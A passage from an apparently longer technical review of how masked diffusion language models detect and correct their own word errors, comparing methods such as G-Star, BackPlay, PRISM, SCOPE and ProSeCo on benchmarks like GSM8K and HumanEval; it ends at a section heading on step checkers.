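The usual baseline for remasking is ReMDM, a sampler from 2025 that in its basic form chooses words at random. Let v be the share of words already written and v′ the share that should be written after the next step. Ordinary sampling keeps every written word and fills each blank with probability (v′ − v)/(1 − v). ReMDM first turns each written word back into a blank with probability σ. To stay on schedule, it then has to fill the existing blanks more often, with probability

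[v′ − (1 − σ)v] / (1 − v)

Suppose half the words are written and the next step should bring the share to 60%. Ordinary sampling fills 20% of the blanks. With σ at 10%, ReMDM erases a tenth of the written words, which leaves 45% of the text in place, so it fills 30% of the original blanks to reach 60%.

If 5% of the written words are wrong, random remasking removes, on average, 19 correct words for every wrong one. Meshchaninov and colleagues also found that ReMDM is very sensitive to how much it remasks, and that a badly chosen setting produced worse text than no remasking.

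One alternative, which takes little computation, is to remask the words to which the generator itself gives a low probability. But training rewards the generator only for its predictions at blanks, so the probability it gives to a word already in place may mean little. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on a model that generates images as a series of tokens. When they replaced some of the visible tokens with others, the model gave the replacements much lower probabilities than the originals. The probabilities that exposed these artificial errors also improved the output when used to choose which tokens to remask. The model's score on GenEval, which checks whether images match their descriptions, rose from 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.87 for a version of ReMDM.

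The results for text are less encouraging. In Meshchaninov and colleagues' experiments, two samplers that relied on the generator's confidence did worse than random remasking. One of them stopped revising soon after the refinement phase began.

### How G-Star trains its detector

Meshchaninov and colleagues' own system, G-Star, trains a detector on the generator's errors in four steps:

1. Take a real text and hide a random share of its words.
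2. Have the diffusion model, whose parameters stay fixed, fill all the blanks at once.
3. Label each word in this draft as an error if it differs from the original.
4. Train the detector to predict the labels from the draft.

For example, the original sentence might be "The museum opened in 1978 after a long delay". If the procedure hides "1978" and "long", and the model writes "1987" and "lengthy", both new words count as errors, although only "1987" is wrong.

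The detector receives the draft, and the user's request if there is one, but not the partly masked text from which the model produced the draft. In training, the visible words in that text all come from the original, so a detector with access to it could learn to mark them as correct without checking them. But during generation, the visible words are those the model wrote earlier, including the errors the detector is supposed to find. Meshchaninov and colleagues withhold the generator's confidence scores for the same reason.

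During generation, G-Star is more likely to remask words with high error scores, and it remasks only late in the process. In a test with random remasking, remasking from the start produced degenerate text, because early drafts consist mostly of guesses that do not fit together. Remasking only during about the last 30% of the process gave the best results.

G-Star's negatives are similar but not identical to the errors that occur in use, because the training drafts contain many words from real text, whereas in use the generator writes every word. A training variant that reduced this difference slightly improved one measure of quality but roughly doubled the compute needed for training.

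One G-Star detector, trained on web pages from the OpenWebText collection, had an AUROC of 94% on drafts of other pages from the same collection. Without further training, it scored 98% on children's stories, 94% on news, 92% on mathematical text and 90% on Python code. These results show that the detector works across subjects, but the same diffusion model wrote all the drafts, so they don't show whether it works on text from other generators.

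The figures may also overstate how well the detector picks out wrong words within a draft. If the test drafts came from texts with anywhere from almost none to almost all of their words hidden, as in training, some were nearly perfect and others nearly all wrong. Part of the detector's AUROC could then come from telling bad drafts from good ones, which does not help it choose words within a single draft.

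### G-Star against a planner trained on random words

DDPD, introduced in *Think While You Generate* (2024), uses one model, the planner, to find the most corrupted positions in a text and a second model to rewrite them. The planner learns from text with some words replaced by random ones. On text and images, DDPD did much better than diffusion models without a planner.

Meshchaninov and colleagues compared DDPD with G-Star and other samplers on texts of 512 tokens. They measured the generated text's perplexity under GPT-2 Large and its diversity, which falls when a text repeats short sequences of words. Because a sampler can improve one by worsening the other, they varied the randomness of each generator and compared the resulting curves of perplexity against diversity.

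DDPD did about as well as random remasking. G-Star used 128 steps and beat every other method, although the others used 512 steps. The researchers attribute DDPD's result to its planner, which revised too little after training on easily spotted errors. The planner was as large as the generator, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the result.

The two systems differ in more than their negatives. DDPD starts from random words instead of blanks, so it has many more errors to remove at first. It also runs its planner at every step, while G-Star writes a quick draft and uses its detector only in a later phase. These differences also affect speed. G-Star took 3.4 seconds per text with 128 steps, compared with 18.9 seconds for DDPD and 9.2 for random remasking, each with 512 steps.

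Meshchaninov and colleagues also state that training G-Star's detector on random corruptions was less effective than training it on the generator's errors. This would be a much fairer comparison, but neither the paper nor its appendices give figures for it.

### One detector, two kinds of negatives

Liu and colleagues do report such a comparison. Their system, BackPlay, adds a small detector to a diffusion model and leaves the model unchanged. To make negative training examples, it hides many words in a real text and has the model predict them. It then puts some of these predictions into a version of the text with fewer words hidden. The detector can therefore learn to spot words that looked reasonable when little of the text was visible but do not fit the words that appeared later.

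For the comparison, Liu and colleagues replaced these predictions with random words from the vocabulary and trained the detector again. They kept the generator, the detector's design and the rules for remasking the same. In a separate test, they kept the rules but chose the words to remask at random. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems solved and, in brackets, the average number of times the generator ran.

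| Words filled per step | No correction | Random remasking | Detector trained on random words | Detector trained on the generator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% (160) | 75.8% (338) | 75.7% (158) | 76.7% (246) |
| 2 | 70.3% (78) | 72.0% (156) | 70.7% (79) | 74.3% (109) |
| 3 | 61.3% (52) | 66.6% (75) | 63.6% (53) | 70.8% (66) |
| 4 | 56.2% (40) | 63.1% (59) | 58.4% (41) | 67.5% (50) |
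| 5 | 47.7% (37) | 51.1% (41) | 49.4% (36) | 59.5% (40) |

At four words per step, the detector trained on the generator's errors raised accuracy by 11.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the one trained on random words. Random remasking also appears to beat the detector trained on random words, but only because it runs the generator more often. With random remasking at two words per step, the generator solved 72.0% of problems in 156 runs, while filling in one word per step without correction solved 75.4% in 160 runs. The detector trained on the generator's errors still improves on uncorrected generation when the number of runs is similar, solving 67.5% in 50 runs compared with 61.3% in 52.

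The run counts also suggest why the detector trained on random words helped so little. Refilling remasked words takes extra computation, yet this detector left the number of runs almost unchanged, so it probably flagged very few words. BackPlay remasks a word only if its error score is above a threshold, and it used the same threshold for both detectors. A lower threshold might have made the random-word detector more useful. The experiment therefore shows that random words make worse negative training examples under these rules, but it doesn't show whether the detector ranked words badly or just gave them all low error scores.

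Random words worked better as negatives on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. At four words per step, the generator solved 24.6% of the problems without correction, 29.8% with the detector trained on random words and 33.8% with the detector trained on the generator's own errors. Random words therefore gave more than half of the gain that the generator's own errors gave, with no increase in the number of runs. This may be because a misplaced word in a program often breaks the syntax, so it resembles a random word more than a wrong number in a calculation does.

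### Why random words make a detector lenient

The calculation of what a detector learns, applied to a single word, accounts for the small number of flags. Suppose the corruption procedure replaces a share r of the words in real text. For a given word in a given place, let p be its probability in real text, given the words around it, and n the probability that the procedure inserts it there. Leaving aside the rare cases in which the inserted word matches the original, the best possible detector gives the word this probability of being sound:

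(1 − r)p / [(1 − r)p + rn]

Suppose that in the sentence about the museum, real text would have "1987" one time in a thousand, but the generator writes it 40% of the time. Let r be 10%. If the procedure picks replacements at random from 50,000 words, n is 1/50,000 and the detector gives "1987" a 99.8% probability of being sound. If the negatives come from the generator, n is 0.4 and the probability falls to 2.2%.

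When trained on random word replacements, the best possible detector would rate a word as more likely wrong than right only if the word's probability in real text were below about one in 450,000. Most of a generator's mistakes are far more plausible than that. Real detectors only approximate this ideal, but the calculation fits both the low number of runs in BackPlay and the caution that Meshchaninov and colleagues saw in DDPD's planner.

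### PRISM

Labelling words differently removes n from the ideal score. *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents PRISM, a system that does this. In its simplest form, PRISM hides some words of a real text, has the generator fill one of the blanks, and labels the new word by whether it matches the original. The detector trains only on words the generator has just filled in, not on original words left in place.

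Consider all the cases in which the generator writes "1987" in the sentence about the museum. The share in which the original also had "1987" is p, however often the generator writes it. If the detector gives the word a score s, its average training loss is

−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

which is smallest when s = p. The ideal score is therefore the word's probability in real text, and it does not depend on the generator.

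This result assumes unlimited training data, with which even filling the blanks with random words would lead to the same ideal score. But nearly all random words would be wrong, so with limited data the detector would be trained on few of the plausible words it has to judge. Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of examples matters. The detector worked better when they filled fewer blanks at once in training, which they explain by saying that filling many at once produces errors that seldom occur in use. It also worked better when they let the generator choose less likely words, which gave the detector a wider range of mistakes to learn from.

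Kim and colleagues applied PRISM to LLaDA and compared it with random remasking on the same fine-tuned model. The table shows the share of problems solved on MBPP and on HumanEval, another set of Python programming problems.

| | HumanEval, 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps | MBPP, 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 25.6% | 34.1% | 36.6% | 18.2% | 27.8% | 31.9% |
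| Random remasking | 26.2% | 34.8% | 42.5% | 19.7% | 28.5% | 32.9% |
| PRISM | 28.0% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 21.8% | 29.1% | 32.3% |

PRISM's advantage over random remasking reached 4.2 points on HumanEval but disappeared with 1,024 steps. Meshchaninov and colleagues found that G-Star's lead over random remasking also shrank as the number of steps grew. Given enough attempts, random remasking reaches most of the errors too.

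The researchers also used the fine-tuned model as a detector for the original LLaDA, which raised the original's HumanEval result from 23.2% to 34.1%. This fits the claim that the ideal score does not depend on the generator, but it is a weak test because the detector is a fine-tuned version of the generator.

### Self-reflective remasking

*Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RemeDi, which starts with random words as negatives and later trains on its own output. The first stage hides a share t of the words and replaces a share 0.4 × t(1 − t) of the rest, at most 10%, with random words. The model learns to fill the blanks and to give each position a confidence score.

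At each step, RemeDi ranks the written words and the blanks together by confidence. It keeps or fills only the highest-ranked positions, and the rest become or stay blank. A word can therefore be remasked without its score falling below a fixed threshold, but scores that are too high for every written word could still protect those words from remasking.

Huang and colleagues compared this first stage with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

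| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1% | 40.1% | 48.2% | 43.4% |
| Fine-tuning with random-word negatives | 83.6% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 44.0% |

(MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.)

The gains are small but appear on all four benchmarks, so random words were of some use as negatives. The comparison does not show whether the generator's own errors would have worked better. Because it changes the generator's training as well as the detector, better choices of what to remask may not account for the whole gain.

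In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards complete answers, so the model can learn from errors in its own output. Accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 71.3% to 73.2% on HumanEval, but fell from 32.6% to 29.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reinforcement learning improves the generator as well as the detector, and a comparison with another reinforcement-learning method suggests that remasking accounts for only a small part of the gain. Starting from the same version of LLaDA, RemeDi's method reached 83.3% on GSM8K after 200 training steps, compared with 82.4% for the other method.

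### Valid words that count as errors

G-Star, BackPlay and PRISM all treat a word as wrong if it differs from the original, so in the sentence about the museum, "lengthy" counts as an error just as "1987" does. Meshchaninov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are only a substitute for labels of real errors, which people would have to mark.

Such labels teach a detector to flag any word that could easily have been different. Kim and colleagues give the example "I ____ to school". Many other words could replace "school", so its probability is low even though nothing is wrong with it. They argue that remasking such a word does no harm because the model will generate another suitable one, but in an appendix they write that remasking it may be redundant or even harmful.

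One of the paper's examples shows how PRISM can do harm. The generator had written a correct program that sorts a list by alternately taking the smallest and largest remaining numbers. PRISM rewrote the program in a more complicated form that failed when the list ran out of numbers.

Kim and colleagues tested a remedy that takes account of how many other words would fit. It requires a detector that predicts a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The adjusted score is

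p × e^H

where H is the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when many words are about equally likely. If 20 words each have a probability of 5%, e^H is 20 and each word's adjusted score is 1. If one word has a probability of 95% and another 5%, e^H is about 1.2 and the less likely word scores only 0.06. The adjustment thus protects a word with many good alternatives but not one with a single strong rival.

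With 256 steps, the adjustment raised MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, from 0.36 to 0.43. But the original PRISM detector, which gives each word a single score, had reached 0.42 with half as much training. The benefit over that detector was clearer with only 64 steps, where MAUVE was 0.20 with the adjustment and 0.13 with the original detector.

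Automatic measures of quality can hide this flaw. Replacing an unusual but suitable word with a more common one tends to lower perplexity, so a detector that flags unusual words may appear to improve a text that had nothing wrong with it. In Meshchaninov and colleagues' tests, more refinement kept lowering perplexity but also reduced diversity, and MAUVE eventually fell. The same happened with random remasking, so the detector cannot be the only cause. Benchmarks with right and wrong answers avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that a detector helps.

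Scoring words one at a time also misses errors in the overall plan. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a program had to read musical notes, some of which are two characters long. The generator wrote a loop that reads one character at a time, and PRISM left it in place. Each word of the loop is reasonable in its context, so finding the mistake requires checking the program as a whole, as verifiers of complete answers do.

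### Modest gains on larger models

Meshchaninov and colleagues also applied G-Star to Dream-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model. They trained a new detector for it on Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, and left the model unchanged.

| Benchmark | Dream-Instruct | With G-Star | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.9 | 71.2 | 1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 46.9 | 47.9 | 1.0 |
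| GSM8K | 81.5 | 81.6 | 0.1 |
| GPQA | 31.0 | 32.8 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval | 53.7 | 54.9 | 1.2 |
| MBPP | 58.0 | 59.4 | 1.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 56.4 | 59.3 | 2.9 |

Every score rose, but by only 1.4 points on average. The baseline scores come from Meshchaninov and colleagues' own runs of Dream-Instruct. On GPQA, HumanEval and IFEval, the model's developers had published higher scores than the model achieved here even with G-Star. The experiment also has no version with random remasking, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the detector's choice of words and how much from rewriting words at all. The high AUROC scores are for the OpenWebText detector, so they don't establish how well this one works.

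If poor negatives were the only obstacle, we might expect a detector trained on the generator's own errors to bring larger gains. The gains may have been small partly because the Dream-Instruct baseline filled one word per step, which avoids the mismatches that come from filling several at once and so leaves a detector less to correct. BackPlay's gains were also small at one word per step, between 0.4 and 2.0 points on four benchmarks, but were between 6.0 and 11.3 points at four words per step.

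The generator may also be unable to correct an error that the detector has found. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) examines three methods that remask words based on the generator's own confidence. One of them, WINO, checks each written word by estimating how likely the generator would be to predict it again if it were blanked out. These estimates closely matched the probabilities from actually blanking out each word, so the check worked as intended. Yet the generator filled in the same word at most of the positions WINO remasked.

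Frković and colleagues compared the three methods with a sampler that fills only the blanks where the generator is confident and never revises them. When LLaDA and Dream wrote in blocks of 32 tokens, a common setting, remasking changed the best accuracy by −0.7 to 1.3 points, averaged over four benchmarks. With blocks of 128, WINO gained 1.3 points on LLaDA and 1.5 on Dream, but it was still less accurate than the sampler without remasking was with blocks of 32. The researchers conclude that the main limit is the generator, not the rule for choosing words, and that effective remasking may require training the generator differently.

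These methods choose words by the generator's confidence, and a trained detector might choose words that the generator is better able to correct. BackPlay's results suggest this is possible, since its detector brought large gains when the generator wrote several words per step, and the generator itself was unchanged. For Dream-Instruct, Meshchaninov and colleagues do not report how many of the remasked words changed, or how many of those changes were improvements. Those two numbers would show whether G-Star's detector chose the wrong words to remask or the generator failed to improve the words it was given.

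## Diffusion models trained to edit their own words

G-Star and BackPlay use separate detectors to choose which words to remask, and the generator then fills the blanks. Some newer diffusion models do both jobs with one network, which overwrites a word it has already written if it assigns a high probability to a different one. The same prediction therefore flags a word and supplies its replacement. The network must still be trained on examples of wrong words, so its developers face the same choice as developers of separate detectors, between random words and the generator's own errors.

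### LLaDA2.1's editor

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, present two editing models, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. At each step, the model predicts a word for every position in the current block, including those it has already filled. Two thresholds determine what changes:

- A blank receives the model's top choice if the probability of that choice is above the first threshold.
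- A written word is replaced by the model's top choice if the two differ and the probability of the new word is above the second threshold.

In the official quality setting, the thresholds are 70% and 50%. Suppose the model has written "The museum opened in 1987". If it now gives "1978" a probability of 60%, it overwrites the year, but at 45% it leaves "1987" in place, even if "1978" is its top choice.

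Editing mainly speeds up generation, because the model can accept less certain words and repair them later. In the fast setting, the larger model wrote 5.9 tokens per run of the network, up from 3.1 for its predecessor, LLaDA2.0, with almost the same average score on 33 benchmarks (72.3 against 72.4). In the quality setting, it wrote 3.6 tokens per run and scored 73.5. The new models also went through a new stage of reinforcement learning, so these figures do not isolate the effect of editing.

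To teach a model to edit, Bie and colleagues replace some words of a real text with random words from the vocabulary and train the model to restore the originals and keep the other words. During generation, however, the model edits its own fluent drafts, in which wrong words are usually plausible.

The earlier calculation for "1987" suggests why this could matter. An editor that matched the ideal detector trained on random replacements could assign "1978" a probability of at most 0.2%, far below the 50% it needs to make the change. After training on the generator's own errors, it could assign "1978" up to 97.8%.

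### Training the editor on its own errors

Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, continued training the smaller LLaDA2.1 model on errors it had made itself. Each training example takes two stages:

1. Hide between 30% and 80% of the words in a real text and have the model predict them.
2. Put some of these predictions into the text, leave the other blanks, and train the model to recover the original.

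The model learns to change an inserted prediction if it is wrong and keep it if it is right. About 5% of the inserted words were still random. Yao trained only a small set of added parameters, using 50,000 English educational web pages. The generation procedure and its thresholds stayed the same.

Before and after this training, Yao tested the model on four benchmarks: CMATH (Chinese primary-school mathematics), PIQA (everyday physical common sense), TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and AIME 2025 (30 competition problems).

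| | CMATH | PIQA | TriviaQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 82.33% | 82.37% | 43.71% | 9 of 30 |
| Accuracy after | 87.80% | 84.00% | 44.59% | 9 of 30 |
| Edits per answer before | 11.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 130.2 |
| Edits per answer after | 7.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 86.0 |
| Tokens per answer before | 280 | 113 | 113 | 5,585 |
| Tokens per answer after | 435 | 92 | 93 | 5,898 |
| Network runs per answer before | 101 | 62 | 66 | 1,548 |
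| Network runs per answer after | 255 | 57 | 64 | 1,566 |

One CMATH problem describes a bus that travels 480 km in 8 hours and asks how far apart two cities are if the journey between them takes 24 hours at the same speed. The original model worked out the speed, 480 / 8 = 60 km/h, and the distance, 60 × 24 = 1440 km, but then gave 4440 km as its final answer. The retrained model did the same calculation and answered 1440 km.

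The original model reasoned correctly but restated the result as 4440 instead of 1440. A number fits there, so "4440" does not look like a random word, and only the earlier line of the answer shows that it is wrong. Yao's shortened transcript does not show whether the model wrote 4440 and failed to correct it, or wrote 1440 and wrongly changed it while editing.

In another problem, the original model calculated 39 × 30 = 1170 and then gave the answer as 11770. Yao found that most of the CMATH gain came from fixing errors like these. The retrained model still made them in 52 of 1,097 answers, about two-fifths of its wrong answers.

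The drop in edits is harder to interpret because BackPlay's detector trained on random words probably flagged too few words, whereas LLaDA2.1's editor sometimes made far too many changes. On a TriviaQA question about which dog breed shares its name with part of Canada's east coast, the original model wrote 7,819 tokens and made 59 edits without giving a usable answer. The retrained model answered "labrador" with no edits. The calculation for an ideal detector predicts too few edits, so it does not fully describe how a real editor behaves.

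Retraining may have made the editor better at choosing what to change. It may also have improved the first drafts, or made the model more reluctant to change its own words, since many of the inserted predictions were correct and needed no change. Yao counts the edits but does not report how many improved the text.

### What else could explain the gain

The experiment lacks a model trained on the same web pages, with the same amount of computation, but with random replacements, so part of the gain may come from extra training of any kind. Yao acknowledges that this comparison is missing and lists it as future work.

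The CMATH result may also be explained by the retrained model writing fewer tokens at a time. It ran the network two and a half times as often per answer, and its average fell from about 2.8 tokens per run to 1.7. BackPlay's results showed that writing fewer tokens at once can raise accuracy considerably without any correction. Tokens per run also fell on PIQA and TriviaQA, where accuracy rose slightly, but not on AIME, where accuracy stayed the same. This pattern does not show that writing fewer tokens per run caused the gains, but a fair test would keep that number the same for both models.

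Yao's baseline was also weak. Bie and colleagues report 95.0% on CMATH for the same model in its quality setting, while Yao measured 82.3% before retraining and 87.8% afterwards. Bie and colleagues' scores on the other three benchmarks are also higher than both of Yao's. Some of the gain from retraining may therefore make up for a problem in Yao's test set-up that the official tests did not have.

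### SCOPE and the effect of extra training

*Revise, Don't Freeze* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a model's own errors with the same amount of ordinary training. It uses LLaDA-8B, which had not learned to edit. At test positions where its own confident prediction was wrong, the model kept the wrong word 70.1% of the time and restored the original only 9.2% of the time.

The training method, SCOPE, hides about half of a text on average and has the model predict the hidden words. It inserts the 30% of predictions with the highest confidence and leaves the rest blank. The model then learns to recover the original words at both the inserted and the blank positions. To produce enough errors to learn from, SCOPE draws the predictions with extra randomness, which raises their error rate from about 5% to between 20% and 45%. Half of the training steps use ordinary masked training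 instead. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

After this training, the model kept 17.0% of its wrong words and restored the original 50.2% of the time.

SCOPE is paired with a sampler called D3IM. At each step, D3IM predicts every position again, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and blanks the rest. A word that has already been written can therefore stay, change or become blank. The table shows the share of problems solved with 64 steps.

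| Training and sampler | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no revision | 55.3% | 18.8% | 14.0% |
| Original model, D3IM | 48.0% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| SCOPE, no revision | 52.8% | 19.2% | 6.7% |
| SCOPE, D3IM | 68.3% | 23.6% | 29.3% |

Revision made the original model worse, and SCOPE training brought little or no benefit without revision. On one mathematics problem, the original model made 274 changes with D3IM, many of which switched the same positions back and forth between a word and a line break. After SCOPE training, typical changes replaced "hour" with "minute" or one digit with another.

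As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the model on the same pages for the same number of steps, but only to fill blanks. With D3IM, this control model solved 46.2% of GSM8K problems, slightly less than the 48.0% solved without extra training. Extra training on ordinary text therefore does not explain SCOPE's gain. It is also less likely to explain Yao's result, although the model and the editing rule were different.

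However, the model never sees a wrong word in the control, so the control cannot show whether practising on its own errors helps more than practising on any errors. Yu and colleagues come closest to testing this with LLaDA-XDLM, a public model trained on a mixture of blanks and random words. With D3IM, it solved 60.3% of GSM8K, about 12 points more than the original LLaDA and 8 fewer than SCOPE. LLaDA-XDLM and SCOPE were trained separately, so the kind of error may not be the only reason for the gap between them.

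The choice of sampler also affects how large the gain looks. Tolerator, a method that drafts and then refines a text without any retraining, solved 65.4% of GSM8K with the original model, only 2.9 points less than SCOPE with D3IM. SCOPE with D3IM had a larger lead on HumanEval, with 29.3% against 21.3%. On MBPP, it beat the unrevised original by 10.4 points with 64 steps but trailed it by 2.6 points with 256. All these results come from single training runs.

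### ProSeCo's comparison with random words

*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison missing from Yao's experiment. Its method, ProSeCo, also trains a model in two passes. In the first, the model fills the blanks in a partly hidden text, as in ordinary training. In the second, the model receives a complete draft made from its own top choice at every position and is trained to recover the original text. The losses from the two passes are added together.

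During generation, ProSeCo alternates between filling blanks and correcting. To correct, the model completes a draft of the whole text, rewrites it up to a set number of times, and replaces the words already in place with the rewritten ones. The remaining positions stay blank for later steps, but the corrected draft influences what goes into them.

Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model on the same data in three ways: with ordinary masking, with a mixture of masking and random replacement, and with ProSeCo. ProSeCo runs the network twice per training step, so they also trained the ordinary masking version for twice as many steps.

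| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5% | 56.9% | 88.9% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary, twice the steps | 62.8% | 56.4% | 89.6% | 48.1% |
| Random replacement, with correction | 64.0% | 56.9% | 89.0% | 48.5% |
| Own errors, no correction | 69.5% | 57.4% | 91.4% | 52.0% |
| Own errors, with correction | 70.1% | 66.9% | 91.3% | 54.4% |

The setting in the last row needs about as much computation as ordinary generation on the first three benchmarks and about a quarter more on MATH. With two to three times as much computation on most of the benchmarks, the scores rose further, to 72.6%, 69.3%, 92.2% and 55.1%.

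Random replacement improved on ordinary training by 5.5 points on HumanEval and 1.9 on MATH, but hardly at all on the other two benchmarks. Doubling the ordinary training gave similar gains. Training on the model's own errors did better on every benchmark, by 2.3 to 10.0 points. This is strong evidence that the model's own errors make better training examples than random words. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Schiff and colleagues doubled the training steps only for the ordinary version, not for the one with random replacement.

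Much of the gain comes from the extra training itself rather than from correction. On HumanEval, the model trained on its own errors scored 11.0 points higher than the ordinary one before it corrected anything, and correction added only 0.6. But on MBPP, training alone added 0.5 points and correction another 9.5. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes the model more robust to imperfect text around the blanks. If so, a model can score better after training on its own errors without getting better at finding them, and Yao's gains could have a similar cause.

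But correction depends on the training. When Schiff and colleagues applied ProSeCo's correction steps to the ordinary model, its score fell from 58.5% to 1.8% on HumanEval and from 88.9% to 60.4% on GSM8K. The ordinary model was trained only to fill in blanks, so rewriting words already in place damaged the text.

### Gains from random replacement

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (*Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, 2025) report more encouraging results for random words. They mask part of a text, replace a tenth of the remaining words with random ones, and train the model to restore both the masked and the replaced words. In each round of revision, the model remasks any written word to which it gives a probability of 90% or less and predicts it again, instead of overwriting it directly.

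To test this, Zhang and colleagues built the Code Revision Benchmark from correct solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems. They automatically replaced one to five tokens in each solution, swapping an operator for another operator, a variable name for another name in the function, or a number for another number. For example, "n % k == 0" becomes "n % k != 0" in a function that tests whether a number is prime. The benchmark keeps only altered programs that fail their tests, so every example contains a real fault. The errors are synthetic, but they are more plausible than the random words used in training.

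The next table compares three versions of LLaDA-8B on programs with one wrong token. Two of them had extra training that differed only in the random replacements. The error-finding column shows how often the wrong token had the lowest probability in the function, and it covers only HumanEval.

| Extra training | Found the error | Repaired after one round | Repaired after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
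| None | 16.5% | 55.1% | 59.5% |
| Masking only | 15.2% | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| Masking and random replacement | 60.8% | 72.5% | 62.3% |

Random replacement made the model about four times as likely to find the error and raised repairs after one round by 12.5 points. After four rounds, the advantage was only 1.4 points, mostly because the model often wrote a code-block marker into a blank first line, and the scoring rule then counted the program as empty. Random replacement kept its advantage in a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters. Over three training runs, that model repaired 28.6% of programs after four rounds with random replacement, compared with 24.3% with masking only.

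The method may work partly because its training loss leaves out the unchanged words. Without them, further rounds of revision raised the small model's success rate from 19.7% to 20.5%. When Zhang and colleagues added them, further rounds lowered it from 20.4% to 18.2%. Yu and colleagues saw a larger effect with SCOPE, whose GSM8K score fell from 68.3% to 57.5% when they included the unchanged words. A model that spends much of its training learning to keep correct words may become too confident in whatever is already written. But ProSeCo includes correct words in its loss and still works well, so including them does not always hurt.

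### From planted errors to the model's own drafts

To check whether their gain depended on the kind of error, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with wrong tokens drawn from the base model's five most likely predictions at each position. On HumanEval, these wrong operators were about 975 times as probable under the model as random operators, and the wrong names were about 494 times as probable as random names.

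The small model trained on random replacements still outperformed the one trained on masking only. It kept 72% of its lead in repairs after four rounds, but only about half of its lead in ranking the wrong token as the least probable. The benefit of training on random replacements can therefore partly carry over to plausible ones.

These are still single planted errors in otherwise correct programs. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models their own failed programs, the models repaired almost none of them, regardless of training. The failed programs differed from the reference solutions by a median of 59 tokens, compared with one token in the basic version of the benchmark. Some of those differences may be harmless, because a problem can have more than one correct solution. But others may come from a wrong overall plan, like the one that PRISM left in place. The test therefore gives no evidence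 that the gain extends to the model's own drafts. It also doesn't show that the gain disappears on them, because the task was too hard for all the models.

Writing new text gives the model another chance to correct its own errors, this time while the draft is still incomplete. Here the results were mixed:

- The small model solved 22% of HumanEval problems, compared with 19% both for masking only and for no extra training. On MBPP, both kinds of extra training made it worse.
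- For the 8-billion-parameter model, neither kind of extra training improved on the original.
- A 16-billion-parameter model scored 62.6% on introductory algebra problems, compared with 57.1% for masking only. On MATH-500, its lead of 3.2 points was within the range of chance.
- On tasks that require filling several uncertain positions at once, the 16-billion-parameter model averaged 62% with remasking, compared with 45% for masking only and 56% for the original.

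These results are compatible with those of Schiff and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues compare training on random wrong words with training on no wrong words, and find that the random words help, most clearly on planted errors. They did not train a version on the model's own errors, which Schiff and colleagues found helped considerably more with writing new text.

### Repair without generation

A model can also be good at repairing damaged text but unable to write any. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, study ELF, a diffusion model that works with continuous vectors instead of words and blanks. ELF gradually turns random noise into a series of vectors that represents a text, then converts these vectors into words. The same network does both jobs. Its training normally alternates between steps where it learns to move from noise towards the vectors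 of real text and steps where it learns to recover the words from real vectors with noise added.

Du and Ma first examined how much a simpler final conversion would lose. A basic linear formula chose the same word as ELF's own network 97.2% of the time. They then restored half of the differing words in each text to the network's choice, varying which half they restored. The differences in perplexity under a separate language model, where lower is better, were small. Restoring rare words first gave about 1% lower perplexity than restoring words at random, while starting with the words the network was least certain about gave about 2% higher perplexity. Two systems that correct the same number of words can therefore affect the output differently, and low confidence is not always a good guide to which corrections matter.

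In a separate experiment, Du and Ma trained one version of ELF only to recover words from noisy vectors and another on the usual mixture of both tasks. After 5,000 training steps, they added noise to the vectors of real texts and measured the share of words each version recovered.

| Test texts | Recovery training only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 97.9% | 93.9% |
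| News articles | 83.2% | 72.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 94.8% | 89.9% |

The version trained only on recovery was better at repairing all three kinds of text. But every text it generated from pure noise was empty. After 50,000 steps, it produced essentially the same sequence over and over. This output had a perplexity of 1.02, so it would look excellent if judged by that score alone.

Du and Ma point out that this failure is expected, because this version never learned to move from noise towards real text. This extreme case does not show that practising repair harms a model that also learns to generate. They got a less predictable result when they took a fully trained ELF model and changed only the procedure for moving from noise to text. The final vectors were nearly as easy to convert into words as before, but the perplexity of the text rose from 23.9 to 45.3.

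## Step and answer checkers in mathematical reasoning

A detector that scores single words can miss a flawed plan, as PRISM did with the program for reading musical notes. Detectors for mathematics usually score larger units. An answer checker, or outcome reward model, scores a whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right. A step checker, or process reward model, scores every step. Most step checkers learn from errors that generators made themselves. Even so, a step checker that finds errors more accurately does not reliably improve a generator's answers more.

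### From step scores to a choice

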